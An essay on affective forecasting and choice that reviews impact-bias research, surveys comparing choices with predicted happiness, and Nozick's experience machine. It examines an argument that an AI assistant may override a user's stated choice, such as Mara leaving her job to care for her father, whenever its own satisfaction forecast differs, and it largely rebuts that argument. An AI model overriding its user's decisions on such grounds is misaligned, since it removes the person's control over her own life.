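# Choosing for reasons other than predicted satisfaction

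## The argument from forecasting errors and the reply to it

Affective forecasting means predicting how one will feel if something happens, as when a student wonders how bad failing an exam would be or a couple decides whether to marry. Since the 1990s, psychologists have compared such predictions with what people later report feeling. People usually get the direction right (a pay rise feels good, a breakup feels bad), but they tend to overestimate how strongly or how long an event will affect their feelings. Psychologists call this the impact bias.

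Some writers argue that if people choose whatever they expect to make them happy, and they expect wrongly, then an adviser with better forecasts could serve them better than they serve themselves. On this view the adviser, who might be a doctor or an AI assistant that handles someone's affairs, may sometimes override a person's stated choice and act on a different judgement of what serves her. One reply is that many choices do not aim at feeling good. People keep promises and look after relatives knowing that they will be somewhat less happy as a result, and a better forecast of how much less happy they will be does not show that they chose wrongly.

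In an invented case, Mara, who is 34, plans to leave a good job to care for her father, who has dementia. She rates her life satisfaction at 7 out of 10 and expects it to fall to 6. Her AI assistant predicts 5. In version A, she goes because she owes it to him. In version B, she goes because she expects lasting guilt if she stays in her job, though the guilt would probably fade.

Mara chooses to leave, and she predicts a 6. The assistant predicts a 5, and nobody knows yet what she will later feel. These numbers concern her subjective wellbeing, meaning how good her life feels or seems to her, which researchers measure by asking about happiness or life satisfaction. An option's predicted satisfaction is the subjective wellbeing that someone, here Mara or the assistant, expects it to bring. A forecasting error is a gap between the prediction and the later feeling. It is relevant to the choice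 only if the choice was based on the prediction.

### How badly people forecast

The best-known experiment concerns tenure, the permanent post that an assistant professor is granted or denied after some years on probation. For *Immune Neglect*, Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998) sent questionnaires to academics at the University of Texas at Austin. Thirty-three assistant professors who had not yet had a tenure decision estimated how happy they would be in general, year by year, after each outcome. Sixty-seven people who had already had one rated how happy they were. Everyone used a scale from 1 (not happy) to 7 (very happy).

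| Outcome and time since the decision | Average forecast | Average report |
|---|---|---|
| Won tenure, years 1–5 | 5.90 | 5.24 |
| Missed tenure, years 1–5 | 3.42 | 4.71 |
| Won tenure, years 6–10 | 5.65 | 5.82 |
| Missed tenure, years 6–10 | 4.97 | 5.23 |

The forecasters expected the decision to make a difference of about two and a half points over the first five years. Among people who had lived through it, the difference was about half a point, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. Only seven people in the sample had missed tenure within the past five years, so the 4.71 figure is unreliable. The forecasts for years six to ten were about right, so these professors knew they would get over a refusal but expected it to take longer than it did.

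The forecasters and the reporters were also different people. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the professors who would have taken a refusal hardest may have worked hardest to avoid one, leaving mostly indifferent people among those who missed tenure. The researchers therefore ran another study on voters in the 1994 election for governor of Texas, questioning the same people before the result and a month after it. Supporters of the losing candidate expected to be at 4.07 on the same seven-point scale but reported 5.33, a little above where they had started. The sample was again small, because the researchers reached only 25 of their 57 voters the second time.

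Most of the error is in predictions about bad events. Students who had never been through a breakup expected to rate their happiness at 3.89 two months after one, while students who had recently been through one reported 5.42. Single students predicted quite accurately how happy a relationship would make them. When Gilbert and colleagues pooled the tenure, election and romance studies, they found that people substantially overestimated the effect of bad events (a correlation of about 0.4) but hardly overestimated the effect of good ones (0.02 to 0.12).

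They list six possible causes, and two matter most here. One is focalism: people who imagine an event focus on it and forget everything else that will fill their days. In an experiment described in the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), Californians and Midwesterners reported almost the same life satisfaction, yet both groups expected Californians to be about 0.6 points ahead on an eleven-point scale because they were thinking about the weather. The other cause is immune neglect. People rationalise and reinterpret their misfortunes until these hurt less, but they don't foresee doing so. Gilbert and colleagues gave students an unflattering verdict on their personality, either from a team of skilled clinicians or from a fallible computer program, whose verdict is easier to dismiss. Across their laboratory studies, forecasters expected to feel equally bad for equally long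 whether or not they could explain the setback away.

Gilbert and colleagues open their article by calling affective forecasts "among the guiding stars by which people chart their life courses". This is an assumption about why people choose as they do, and the experiments don't test it. The researchers measured predictions and feelings, and the participants in the tenure study weren't choosing whether to have tenure.

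### How much of the error comes from the question

In a typical forecasting study, researchers tell people to imagine an event and then ask how happy they will be "in general". Weeks later they ask how happy people are in general, without mentioning the event. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) suspected that people take the first question to be about the event. Before the 2008 American presidential election, they asked students how happy they would be if Barack Obama won. Supporters of his opponent, John McCain, predicted about 3 on a nine-point scale. After the election, McCain supporters who rated their happiness in general were far happier than they had forecast, by 1.44 standard deviations. Those who instead rated how happy they were about Obama's victory were almost exactly as unhappy as they had forecast.

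A follow-up study supported the suspicion. Of the students who answered the "in general" question about an election, 75 to 81 per cent (depending on the wording of the options) said they had taken it to mean their feelings about the result. For a question about exam grades, the figure was 57 to 63 per cent. Levine and colleagues then pooled 84 forecasting studies. The overestimate was large (0.80 standard deviations) when researchers asked about feelings in general after a delay, and it disappeared when they asked about feelings about the event straight away. When they asked about the event after a delay, the estimate was 0.37. Levine and colleagues count this as no significant bias, but the confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.78, so the bias could be fairly large.

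Wilson and Gilbert (2013) replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* that the pooled analysis left out many contrary studies and miscoded some of those it included, and that the claim fails once the errors are corrected. The dispute is about how intense feelings are, and Levine and colleagues say they did not test how long feelings last. They also accept that focalism is real. People do seem to overestimate how much a single event will affect their lives as a whole, though the size of the error is unsettled.

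The distinction between feelings about an event and feelings in general matters for Mara's guilt in version B. Levine and colleagues cite a diary study from before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Participants' day-to-day emotions were no different afterwards, but they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger about the attacks themselves. Mara may likewise be right that she would feel terrible whenever she thought of having left her father to others, but wrong that this would make her life worse in general.

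### The argument in four premises

The case for override then goes as follows.

1. People choose an option because they expect it to make them feel best. (This is the aim premise.)
2. They forecast their feelings badly.
3. The adviser forecasts their feelings better than they do.
4. Correcting an error about means serves the person's own end.

So when the two forecasts point to different options, the adviser serves the person's own goal by acting on the better forecast, and may override her.

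Much of the argument's appeal is that it seems to impose nothing. Suppose a passenger tells a taxi driver to take the bridge because she wants to catch a train. The bridge is closed, so the driver takes the tunnel, which goes against her instruction but does what she wanted. If every choice is an instruction about how to reach the best feeling, an assistant that knows better which option leads to that feeling may also go against the choice.

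Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is open to question. The driver could have said that the bridge was closed. Telling someone about her error corrects it, whereas override changes what happens to her without changing her belief. The premise about correcting errors therefore supports advice at least as well as override, and a defender of override needs a further reason to override someone's choice when telling her would be enough. The reply discussed here is an objection to the aim premise instead, so the rest of this section does not dispute the step to override.

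The aim premise is a claim about people's motives, and it is easy to confuse with a claim about what is good for them. Philosophers have three main theories of what is good for a person. According to hedonism, only pleasant and unpleasant experience makes a person's life go well or badly for her. According to the desire-satisfaction theory, her life goes well to the extent that her desires are fulfilled, whether or not she feels satisfied. According to the objective-list theory, several things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, are good for her whether or not she wants or enjoys them.

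A hedonist can consistently reject the aim premise. She may agree that Mara is not trying to feel good, but add that Mara is mistaken about her own good. That is a different argument, because it appeals to Mara's welfare instead of her aim, and the hedonist has to defend hedonism to make it. The four-premise argument was attractive because it seemed to need no theory of the good life.

### The dispute in medical ethics

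The medical ethicists Rosamond Rhodes and James Strain made this kind of argument about patients. A patient who expects illness or treatment to ruin her life may put off seeing a doctor or refuse an operation, and if the impact bias is real, she is probably too pessimistic. Gligorov (2009), in *Reconsidering the Impact of Affective Forecasting*, reports that Rhodes and Strain compare the bias to a psychological distortion that disables decisional capacity, the ability to make a particular medical decision. Doctors must respect the decisions of patients who have this capacity. Rhodes and Strain conclude that "some degree of paternalism may, therefore, be justified".

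Gligorov answers that the bias does not impair decisional capacity. To have capacity, a patient must understand the diagnosis and the options, appreciate how they apply to her, and be able to give reasons for her decision that fit her values. Someone who refuses an amputation because she thinks she would never be happy again can do all of this. One might object that appreciating an amputation includes having some idea of what life after it is like. Gligorov excludes this by limiting the requirement to medical information, and the reply depends heavily on that limit.

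Her other argument is harder to answer. When depression leads a patient to refuse treatment, doctors can treat the depression and restore her normal reasoning. With the impact bias, there is no comparable normal state to restore, because nearly everyone has the bias. People who recover from one misfortune misremember how they felt and make the same mistake about the next. If the bias destroyed capacity, hardly any patient would have capacity.

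This protects the patient's right to decide, but it comes close to granting the aim premise. Gligorov writes that each person's idea of a good life "rests on convictions about what is necessary for happiness", and she takes the research to show that these convictions are mostly false. On her account, patients reason consistently from their values, but those values are bad guides to the happiness they are meant to bring. Gligorov also declines to argue about "hard" paternalism, the kind that does not depend on any lack of capacity, so a defender of override could accept everything she says about capacity and appeal to hard paternalism instead. She does not argue here that some choices aim at something other than happiness.

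### Whether the adviser forecasts better

People's poor forecasts of their own happiness do not show that anyone else can forecast it well. Gligorov acknowledges that the research exposes mistakes about happiness without predicting what will make anyone happy. She still thinks a doctor is better placed to forecast than the patient, because the doctor has watched many other patients recover and reasons from what usually happens. She even says that a doctor who knows about the bias will forecast without error.

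This claim is too strong, because people misjudge other people's feelings as well as their own. In one study in the Happier Lives Institute's review, healthy people estimated the happiness of people with a chronic illness such as diabetes or asthma at 3.9 on a nine-point scale, while people with such an illness reported 5.9. An outsider who imagines herself in the other person's place brings her own biases. Any advantage an outsider has comes from records of how similar people fared, and whether an AI assistant bases its forecasts on anything like that is an empirical question.

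Nobody seems to have directly tested whether a language model can forecast a person's satisfaction more accurately than she can. Searches of recent preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compared both forecasts with how satisfied she turned out to be. The closest work asks models to estimate how satisfied people are now. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models the survey profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries, including income, health and marital status. On a ten-point scale, the models' estimates differed from people's actual answers by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for ordinary regression, a standard statistical method. The errors were largest for the least satisfied people.

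The average error of more than a point and a half is larger than the gap between Mara's 6 and the assistant's 5. The models also overestimated how much unemployment and poor health lower people's satisfaction, which matters because Mara is about to leave her job. And they gave too little weight to how free people feel to run their own lives, a relevant weakness in an adviser that is deciding whether to override someone.

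Those were small or older models. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, tested six newer ones, among them GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 93,901 people. All six reproduced the general pattern that richer people are on average more satisfied and differ less from one another in satisfaction. But they understated the spread of satisfaction among people on similar incomes by 24 to 60 per cent, predicting that individuals would be closer to the typical person of their kind than they were. That may be tolerable for a government planning a policy, but it is a more serious fault in a forecast about one woman and her father, since the open question is how far she differs from the typical carer.

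An assistant might still forecast Mara's satisfaction better than she does. A survey profile contains little information about a person, and Powdthavee cites evidence that richer personal information restores much of the missing variation. An assistant that had read years of her messages would have far more information about her than these models had about anyone. But the premise that the adviser forecasts better is still a conjecture, and the impact bias does not support it here. People typically expect a bad event to make them more miserable than it does. Correcting for that error would suggest a figure above Mara's own 6, but the assistant's figure is below it. The assistant would need other grounds, perhaps that the strain of caring never lets up. The Happier Lives Institute argues that people adapt poorly to conditions that keep demanding their attention, and tend to underestimate the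 effects of those conditions. Looking after a parent with dementia could well be one, though the review does not discuss it.

### What the reply denies

Someone who gives the reply can accept that Mara's satisfaction will fall to 5, as the assistant predicts, and that the impact bias is as large as Gilbert and colleagues think. This is because the reply is an objection to the aim premise.

In version A, Mara already expects to be worse off if she goes. She is at 7 now and forecasts 6 for going, and nothing in the case suggests that she expects staying to bring her below 6. If she were trying to feel as good as possible, she would stay, on her own figures as well as the assistant's. She goes because she owes it to her father. Learning that she will drop two points instead of one corrects her estimate of how much worse she will feel, but it doesn't show that going is a poor way to achieve her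 aim, because she wasn't aiming to feel good. She may still want to know, and a forecasting error can be large enough to matter even to a choice like hers, but that requires a separate argument.

A defender of the aim premise might say that version A is version B in nobler language, because Mara says she owes it to him but acts to escape feeling bad. She would no doubt feel bad if she stayed, but in version A this would be because she believed she had failed him. Her belief that she owes him something therefore comes before the guilt and does not depend on how long the guilt would last. Insisting that she must secretly be managing her feelings assumes the aim premise, which is the point in dispute.

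In version B the aim premise is true of her. She goes to avoid guilt, which makes sense only if she expects staying to leave her below 6. That is a forecast about how long a painful emotion will last, the kind that immune neglect distorts. If the guilt faded, staying would bring her back to about 7, and she would have given up her job for relief that was coming anyway. The argument for override has real force here, but the evidence that the assistant forecasts better is no stronger than before. The assistant could still tell her that guilt of this kind tends to fade instead of overriding her choice.

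For the argument to work, only the choice in front of the adviser has to aim at feeling best, not every human choice. The reply likewise requires only that some choices resemble version A, and surveys can help show how many do. The assistant cannot tell which Mara it is dealing with from her plan and forecast alone, because both Maras have made the same plan and forecast a 6.

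## What surveys show about happiness and choice

A survey can test the aim premise by asking people which of two options they would choose and, separately, which would make them happier. If people choose whatever they expect to make them feel best, their two answers should match. Mara's answers in version A would differ, because she would choose to go although she expects to be happier if she stays.

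Many economists use survey answers about happiness to put a value on things that nobody buys or sells, such as protection from floods or terrorism. In doing so, they assume that people choose what they think will maximise their wellbeing. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, tested that assumption on 2,699 people. They compared each choice with the happiness people predicted, not the happiness they later felt, so forecasting errors don't affect the test. If someone predicts more happiness from one option but would choose the other, she isn't following her own prediction, whether or not it is accurate.

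The respondents were 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults interviewed by telephone, and 633 students at Cornell University. The researchers wrote 13 scenarios, each with a choice between two options. In one, a job pays $80,000 a year and allows seven and a half hours of sleep a night, while an otherwise identical job pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and allows only six. Respondents said which job they thought they would choose and which they thought would give them "a happier life as a whole". Other versions of the questionnaire asked about satisfaction with life, or about feelings in a typical week. The students answered ten scenarios, the patients six, and the telephone sample only the one about sleep.

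### How often people choose against their own forecast

In 83 per cent of cases on average, people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier. In the other 17 per cent of cases, which the researchers call reversals, they would choose the other option. The rate of reversals varied a great deal between scenarios. The table gives the results for students who answered both questions and expected a difference in happiness. The hit-and-run row comes from the patients, because the students did not get that scenario.

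| First option / second option | Happier with first, would choose second | Happier with second, would choose first |
|---|---|---|
| Apple / orange | 3% | 2% |
| Higher salary, but below colleagues' / lower salary, but above colleagues' | 2% | 14% |
| Fly to a family gathering / save the $500 fare | 12% | 5% |
| Shelve library books two hours a week / pay a $15 weekly fee | 5% | 14% |
| Get to a concert on time / stop to report a hit-and-run | 7% | 12% |
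| Go to a concert / keep a promise to attend a friend's birthday dinner | 15% | 7% |
| Stay up with friends / go to bed | 6% | 17% |
| More sleep / more income | 23% | 1% |
| Artistic legacy / more income | 17% | 8% |
| Highly selective, isolated college / less selective, sociable college | 3% | 22% |
| Interesting internship / boring internship that helps a career | 35% | 3% |

The choice between an apple and an orange was a check on the method. Almost nothing except enjoyment depends on which fruit someone eats, so nearly everyone should give matching answers, and 95 per cent did. The other 5 per cent is a rough estimate of how many reversals come from carelessness or misreading. In the internship question, 38 per cent gave reversals. Benjamin and colleagues based that scenario and three others on the decisions students listed as the most important in their lives. Most respondents had at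 least one reversal, and very few had them in half or more of the scenarios, so a few eccentric people don't account for the result.

The 83 per cent is weaker support for the aim premise than it looks. When the happier option is also the kinder or more meaningful one, a person who cares only about kindness or meaning will choose it too, so a match between choice and predicted happiness is consistent with almost any aim. The researchers showed this by asking some patients to choose several times between a career as a painter with a lasting legacy and one with a higher income, changing the income each time. At any one income about 12 per cent gave a reversal, but 22 per cent did so for at least one of the incomes. The additional people had looked like happiness maximisers only because, at the first income, they didn't have to choose between happiness and something else.

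Seven of the 13 scenarios set money against something else (sleep, time, friends, a short commute, a family visit, a legacy, earning more than one's colleagues), and in all seven people leaned further towards money when choosing than when predicting which option would make them happier. For example, more students chose $20,000 a year over artistic immortality than predicted they would be happier with the money. This is poor evidence that people nobly sacrifice happiness to duty, but the reply to the argument for override doesn't depend on their doing so. Someone who takes the better-paid job while expecting to be less happy in it is a counterexample to the aim premise, whatever we think of her priorities.

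Some respondents would do their duty at some cost to their happiness, while others would neglect it even though they expected doing it to make them happier. Fifteen per cent of the students expected the concert to make them happier but would keep their promise to the friend, as in Mara's version A but on a smaller scale. Seven per cent expected to be happier keeping the promise but would go to the concert. Among the patients who imagined witnessing a hit-and-run on the way to a concert, 7 per cent would stop and report it at some cost to their happiness, while 12 per cent expected to be happier if they reported it but would drive on. Those 12 per cent seem to have expected to feel bad about driving on, and were hardly giving up happiness for a higher aim.

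### How much predicted happiness explains

Reversals show that something besides predicted happiness affects choice, but not what it is or how much it matters. To find out, Benjamin and colleagues asked the students to compare each pair of options on eleven other aspects of life: family happiness, health, romance, social life, control over one's life, spirituality, fun, social status, freedom from boredom, physical comfort and sense of purpose.

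Their model supposes that people choose as if maximising a function U(H(X), X), where H is the happiness they predict for themselves and X stands for the other aspects. An aspect can matter indirectly, because it makes the person happier, or directly. For a small difference between two options,

ΔU ≈ (∂U/∂H) ΔH + (∂U/∂X) ΔX.

If the aim premise is true, the second term is zero, because a sense of purpose would attract people only by making them happier. Among students who predicted the same happiness, it should therefore make no difference to choice. The researchers tested this with a regression, which estimates how strongly each rating is related to choice when the other ratings are held constant.

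The aim premise fails the test, because effects this large would appear less than one time in ten thousand if none of the eleven other aspects had any effect. The size of the effects gives the reply less support. Predicted happiness alone explained 38 per cent of the variation in the students' choices (an R² of 0.38), the eleven other aspects explained 21 per cent, and all twelve together explained 41 per cent. A one-point rise in predicted happiness on a seven-point scale was associated with a rise of 0.46 points in choice on a six-point scale. The corresponding rise was 0.12 for sense of purpose, 0.08 each for control over one's life and family happiness, and 0.06 for social status. The students also offered the most time for happiness, an average of 69 minutes, when asked how many minutes a week they would spend to raise each aspect by one point out of ten.

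When happiness was added to the regression, the coefficient for health fell from 0.07 to 0.00, so health seems to have mattered only because students expected it to make them happier. The coefficient for social status fell only from 0.07 to 0.06, so they apparently wanted status whether or not it would make them happier. The coefficient for purpose fell from 0.21 to 0.12, which suggests that a little over half of its influence on choice did not depend on expected happiness.

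Measurement error could produce this pattern even if the aim premise were true. If the happiness question measures happiness only roughly, answers to the purpose question may partly reflect happiness that the first question failed to measure. To correct for this, the researchers had 230 students take the survey twice and estimated how noisy the answers were. After the correction, the coefficient for happiness rose to 0.59, and those for purpose, control, family happiness and status also rose slightly, so aspects other than happiness still helped predict choices.

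Predicted happiness is by far the best single predictor of choice, and a defender of the aim premise can fairly cite this. But the correlation does not show whether the expected happiness or some other reason for the choice came first. A student may expect to enjoy her friend's birthday dinner because she thinks she ought to be there, just as Mara's guilt in version A would follow from her sense of obligation. The regression then attributes the obligation's effect on her choice to happiness. Benjamin and colleagues think the aspects they did not measure probably make the happiness coefficient too large.

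Happiness also counts for less in bigger decisions. It explained 56 per cent of the variation in choices between fruits but only 24 per cent for the two internships. Adding the other aspects raised the internship figure to 37 per cent. Family happiness (0.21), purpose (0.17) and status (0.16) were not far behind the student's own happiness (0.27). An assistant that assumed its user wants whatever is predicted to satisfy her most would do well on snacks, where she doesn't need its help, and much worse on careers.

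The wording of the question also matters. The patients' choices departed from predicted life satisfaction in 11 per cent of cases, and from predicted happiness in 17 per cent, whichever of the two happiness questions was used. Satisfaction with life is more of a judgement than a feeling, and someone may well judge her life more satisfactory because she did what she thought right. Because predicted life satisfaction matched choice better than predicted happiness did, it is less obvious that people choose on the basis of how they will feel.

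### Are the reversals real?

The internship figure needs particular care. Someone who answers both questions in a row may assume that the researchers want two different answers. So 201 of the students first answered only one question for each scenario, half of them about choice and half about happiness. *Do People Seek to Maximize Happiness?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2010), the working version of the same paper, reports the results for each scenario.

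The most striking reversals in the study depend on whether the same students answered both questions. Among students who answered both, 38 per cent expected the boring, useful internship to make them happier and 70 per cent would choose it. When separate groups answered, 61 per cent expected it to make them happier and only 50 per cent would choose it. The gap changed direction, although in groups this small that could be chance. The gap on the college question also changed direction, and there chance is a less likely explanation: 16 per cent expected the sociable college to make them happier, and 29 per cent would choose it. Perhaps students who are asked only about happiness include the good job they will eventually get, while those who have just been asked what they would choose take "happiness" to mean fun.

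Other results hold up better. When each student answered only one question, 46 per cent of those asked about happiness expected to be happier with more income and less sleep, and 66 per cent of those asked about choice would choose that option. Across the 13 comparisons possible between the two designs, the average gap between choice and predicted happiness was 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both questions and 7.4 points, about two-thirds as large, when different people did. The conclusion that people sometimes choose against their own forecasts is safer than any particular percentage.

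Weakness of will might explain some of the rest. Of the students deciding whether to stay up with friends, 17 per cent expected to be happier if they went to bed but would stay up anyway, which looks more like temptation than principle. To detect such cases, the researchers asked many respondents a third question: which option would you *want* yourself to choose? The answer is a rough measure of endorsement, meaning a person's considered approval of a desire or value that motivates her. It differed from the predicted choice in 28 per cent of cases overall, though the 2010 version gives no breakdown by scenario. When the researchers dropped those cases from the regression, the coefficients for happiness and sense of purpose both rose.

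Respondents disagreed with their own choices 28 per cent of the time, which is higher than the average rate at which choice departed from predicted happiness. What people say they would do is therefore an imperfect guide to what they approve of doing. Someone who defends overriding people's choices could cite this figure, since it suggests that some stated choices deserve less deference. But it does not support replacing those choices with the happiest option, because the respondents who disagreed with their own choices did not simply want to be happier.

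All these choices were also hypothetical, and people may describe themselves as more dutiful than they are. Such social pressure would create reversals that would not occur in real life. Benjamin and colleagues reply that social pressure would normally push people towards the lower-paid option, whereas their respondents kept leaning towards the money. This is a good answer for the money scenarios, but it doesn't apply to the birthday dinner, where respondents would like to be seen keeping the promise.

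### Real choices and a longer list of wants

The same team's *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?* (2014) examined a real decision: how new doctors choose their residencies, the hospital posts in which they train. Members of the team have since cited it as evidence that real choices, like hypothetical ones, depart systematically from what people believe would make them happiest. This reduces the worry that people give up happiness only in hypothetical choices, though it doesn't show whether the doctors were right to do so.

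*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) is a later, much larger study of what people want besides happiness. It uses more than half a million choices by 896 people about 126 aspects of life. The respondents worked on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and were not a representative sample of Americans. They first rated aspects of their own lives from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes to two aspects, with everything else staying the same. For example, a respondent might choose between four more points of "the happiness of your family" and five more points of having her culture and traditions honoured. From these choices the researchers estimated how much people valued one extra point of each aspect.

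Respondents valued family, money and health most. According to the first version of the paper, whose main estimates rest on the same 896 people, they typically valued the leading aspects in these areas 5 to 20 times as much per point as the average aspect. Parents valued their children's health 67 times as much as the average aspect. Life satisfaction was worth only about twice the average, and feeling happy was worth a similar amount. The researchers also cite Adler, Dolan and Kavetsos (2017) and work of their own as showing that people will give up happiness and life satisfaction for other things and often value those things more.

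This is hard to reconcile with the 2012 regression, in which happiness mattered far more than family. The respondents may explain part of the difference, since the students had a median age of 21 and the later sample included many parents. The questions also differed. The students judged whole options, such as a job or a college, and anything good about an option tends to raise the happiness people expect from it. The 2025 respondents judged one more point of happiness with everything else held fixed, which removes most of the reasons for expecting to be happier.

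It is doubtful that anyone can really answer such a question. A parent who chooses her child's health over her own happiness is supposed to imagine the child recovering while she feels no better. If she can't, some of the value she puts on the child's health is the value of her own relief. Respondents could tick a box to say that two aspects went together, but a parent who didn't think to tick it would still count as preferring her child's health to her own happiness. The result supports, but does not prove, the view that people care about their families for the families' sake.

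The first version also ranked prosocial aspects, those about benefiting other people in general, in the bottom tenth, alongside signs of status and global public goods. The revised version's abstract does not mention prosocial aspects, so their low rank is provisional. The revision adds a range of estimates, from ones that take the answers at face value to ones that correct, probably too strongly, for people's wish to look good. That correction seems unlikely to raise the rank of prosocial aspects, because people tend to exaggerate their concern for others. In the first version, how good it looks to want something explained about 15 per cent of the variation in the estimates.

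If the ranking holds, the surveys support some versions of the reply better than others. Mara is giving up her job for her father, and people seem most willing to put family ahead of their own happiness. Someone who plans to give up the same job to help strangers could have just as good a reason, but the surveys suggest that fewer people would make that choice.

### Error or value

The psychologist Christopher Hsee explains reversals differently. As Benjamin and colleagues describe his work, he thinks people making a choice give too little weight to how they will feel and too much to considerations that seem rational, such as the size of a payoff or anything with a number attached. He calls this lay rationalism. A shopper might buy the sound system with the better specifications while predicting that she would enjoy the other one more. On this view, a reversal is a mistake, and the person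 has no further aim that would justify it.

Lay rationalism would strengthen the case for override in one respect. If people ignore their own forecasts when they choose, the adviser does not have to forecast better than they do. It could tell Mara that she has failed to act on her own figures.

Hsee's theory predicts the lean towards money, as Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge, but several other results fit it less well. More students gave up happiness to keep a promise to a friend than to break it, although a promise is not a quantity. Sense of purpose isn't a quantity either, and it had the largest coefficient after happiness. In an additional survey, the researchers asked 209 students whether they would rather have been born in 1950 or 1990. Nine per cent chose 1990 although they thought they would have been happier born in 1950, and only 1 per cent did the reverse. Students also chose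 a world in which women have their present political and economic freedoms over one without them more often than their predictions of their own happiness would suggest. These answers could be miscalculations, but people who value freedom would also give them.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a mistake. Economists usually judge what is good for someone by her informed choices, so they take a reversal to show that she values something besides happiness. Psychologists in Hsee's tradition often judge it by experienced wellbeing, so they take the same reversal to be an error. The psychologists' reading makes sense for a sound system, which is mostly for enjoyment. But applying it to a birthday dinner or a sick father assumes that these too are ways of producing good feelings, which is the point in dispute.

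More data could still narrow the disagreement, and the simplest way to get it is to ask people. When Benjamin and colleagues asked students about any reversals they had made, only 7 per cent said they were mistakes, although 23 per cent thought they would regret them. Many explained that they were weighing their own happiness against that of family or friends, or short-lived happiness against long-term goals such as a career. These reports are weak evidence, because a person strongly influenced by lay rationalism would also think her choice sensible, and someone who gives up happiness now for a career may expect the career to make her happy later.

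A better test would show people their choice and their happiness prediction side by side and let them revise their answers. If they had merely overlooked their feelings, many should switch to the option they expect to make them happier. If they were pursuing something else, they should keep their choice and be able to say what they were pursuing. The existing survey offers weak evidence against simple oversight. The gap between choice and predicted happiness was larger among people who answered both questions, and so could notice the conflict, than between groups who answered one question each. But this could also be because respondents assumed that two questions called for different answers.

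Researchers could also vary what the extra income can be used for. Lay rationalism predicts that people will lean towards the option with the impressive figure, even when the extra money buys nothing they care about. If people instead value what the money is for, their preference should be stronger when the extra income can go to their families or their security than when it can't. None of the 13 scenarios varies how the extra income can be used.

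The most direct test would be to follow people through a real decision, record what they predicted and what they chose, and ask them some years later whether they would choose the same way again. If some were less happy, as they had expected, but stood by their choice, it would be hard to say they had miscalculated. But Gilbert and colleagues found that people reinterpret their misfortunes until they hurt less, and people may come to approve of their mistakes in the same way. Researchers would therefore need to ask people for their reasons at the outset and compare these with the reasons they give later.

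## The experience machine

Respondents who pick the less happy option in a survey may have thought too little about how they will feel. Those feelings are harder to overlook when the happier option is a lifetime of bliss. In *The Experience Machine*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) described a machine that gives people any experience they like. Neuropsychologists stimulate a woman's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She picks two years of experiences from a large library, comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to pick the next two years, and goes back in. Inside, she believes that everything is really happening. Anyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside. Nozick asked whether we would plug in for life, and assumed we would not.

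The case rules out a forecasting error, because whoever runs the machine knows that its users will feel wonderful. They would also rate their lives very highly in a questionnaire, since they would believe they had written the novel. Someone who understands and believes the offer but still turns it down is not choosing what she expects to make her feel best.

Nozick gives three reasons for refusing to plug in. First, we want to do certain things, and often we want the experience of doing them only because we want to do them. Second, we want to be a certain kind of person, and he thinks someone who has floated in a tank for years is not brave, kind or witty, because "there's no way he is". Third, we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. Nozick then imagines more machines to supply what the first one lacks. A transformation machine would turn us into whoever we wanted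 to be, and a result machine would produce any result in the world that we would have produced ourselves. He thinks we would still object, and he is most disturbed that such machines live our lives for us.

The two versions of Mara would respond differently to the machine, which could give her the experience of nursing her father while strangers looked after him. In version A this would be useless to her, because she owes him her care and he would not be getting it. In version B she wants to escape guilt, and the machine would relieve it better than leaving her job would.

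### Two arguments from one refusal

Philosophers often conflate two arguments that start from people's refusal to enter the machine. One is that many people must want something besides good experiences, since they would refuse the machine even though life in it would feel better than life outside. The other moves from what people want to what is good for them: if so many of us want contact with reality for its own sake, it must be good for us in itself, and hedonism is false.

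The disputed step is from people wanting something to its being good. Lorenzo Buscicchi points out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* that this step fails as a deduction. Most people value wealth, but it does not follow that anyone who doesn't is making a mistake. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, which is that people care about reality because it is worth caring about. A hedonist can then offer a different explanation.

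In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick wrote that connection to reality is "important whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it is important. His argument therefore does not rest on our desires. A hedonist can agree that we desire this connection, but will deny that it is important.

The reply to the argument for override needs only the argument about wants, because the aim premise is about motives, not welfare. The reply doesn't require everyone to refuse the machine, but it does require people to refuse for reasons other than how good they expect to feel. Someone who stays out because she thinks the machine will break down is still trying to feel as good as possible, so her refusal is consistent with the aim premise.

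The two arguments call for different survey questions. "Would you plug in?" is about what people want, whereas "What would be best for you?" is about their welfare. A devoted parent might answer that plugging in would be best for her but that she would never do it. David Bourget and David Chalmers asked the first question in their large 2020 survey of philosophers. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 13 per cent of 1,642 respondents accepted or leaned towards entering the machine, and 77 per cent towards staying out. In *Editors' thoughts*, Bourget and Chalmers say that perhaps they should have asked whether it is rational to enter. They kept to Nozick's own question, which was the right one for the aim premise.

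### What people choose

The philosopher Dan Weijers gave first-year philosophy and marketing students questionnaires that each contained one of seven versions of the case (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2013). Of the 79 who read Nozick's version, 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality.

Felipe De Brigard had already asked people whether they would leave the machine, rather than enter it, in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). As The Chronicle of Higher Education describes his scenario, a man comes to the door, explains that the person's whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether she would like to be unplugged. De Brigard put this to 72 students in three groups of 24. He told one group that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 13 per cent wanted to leave. He told another that they were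 multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and half wanted to leave. He told the third nothing about their real lives, and 54 per cent wanted to leave. In a further version he added that real life was nothing like the life they knew, and 59 per cent preferred to stay.

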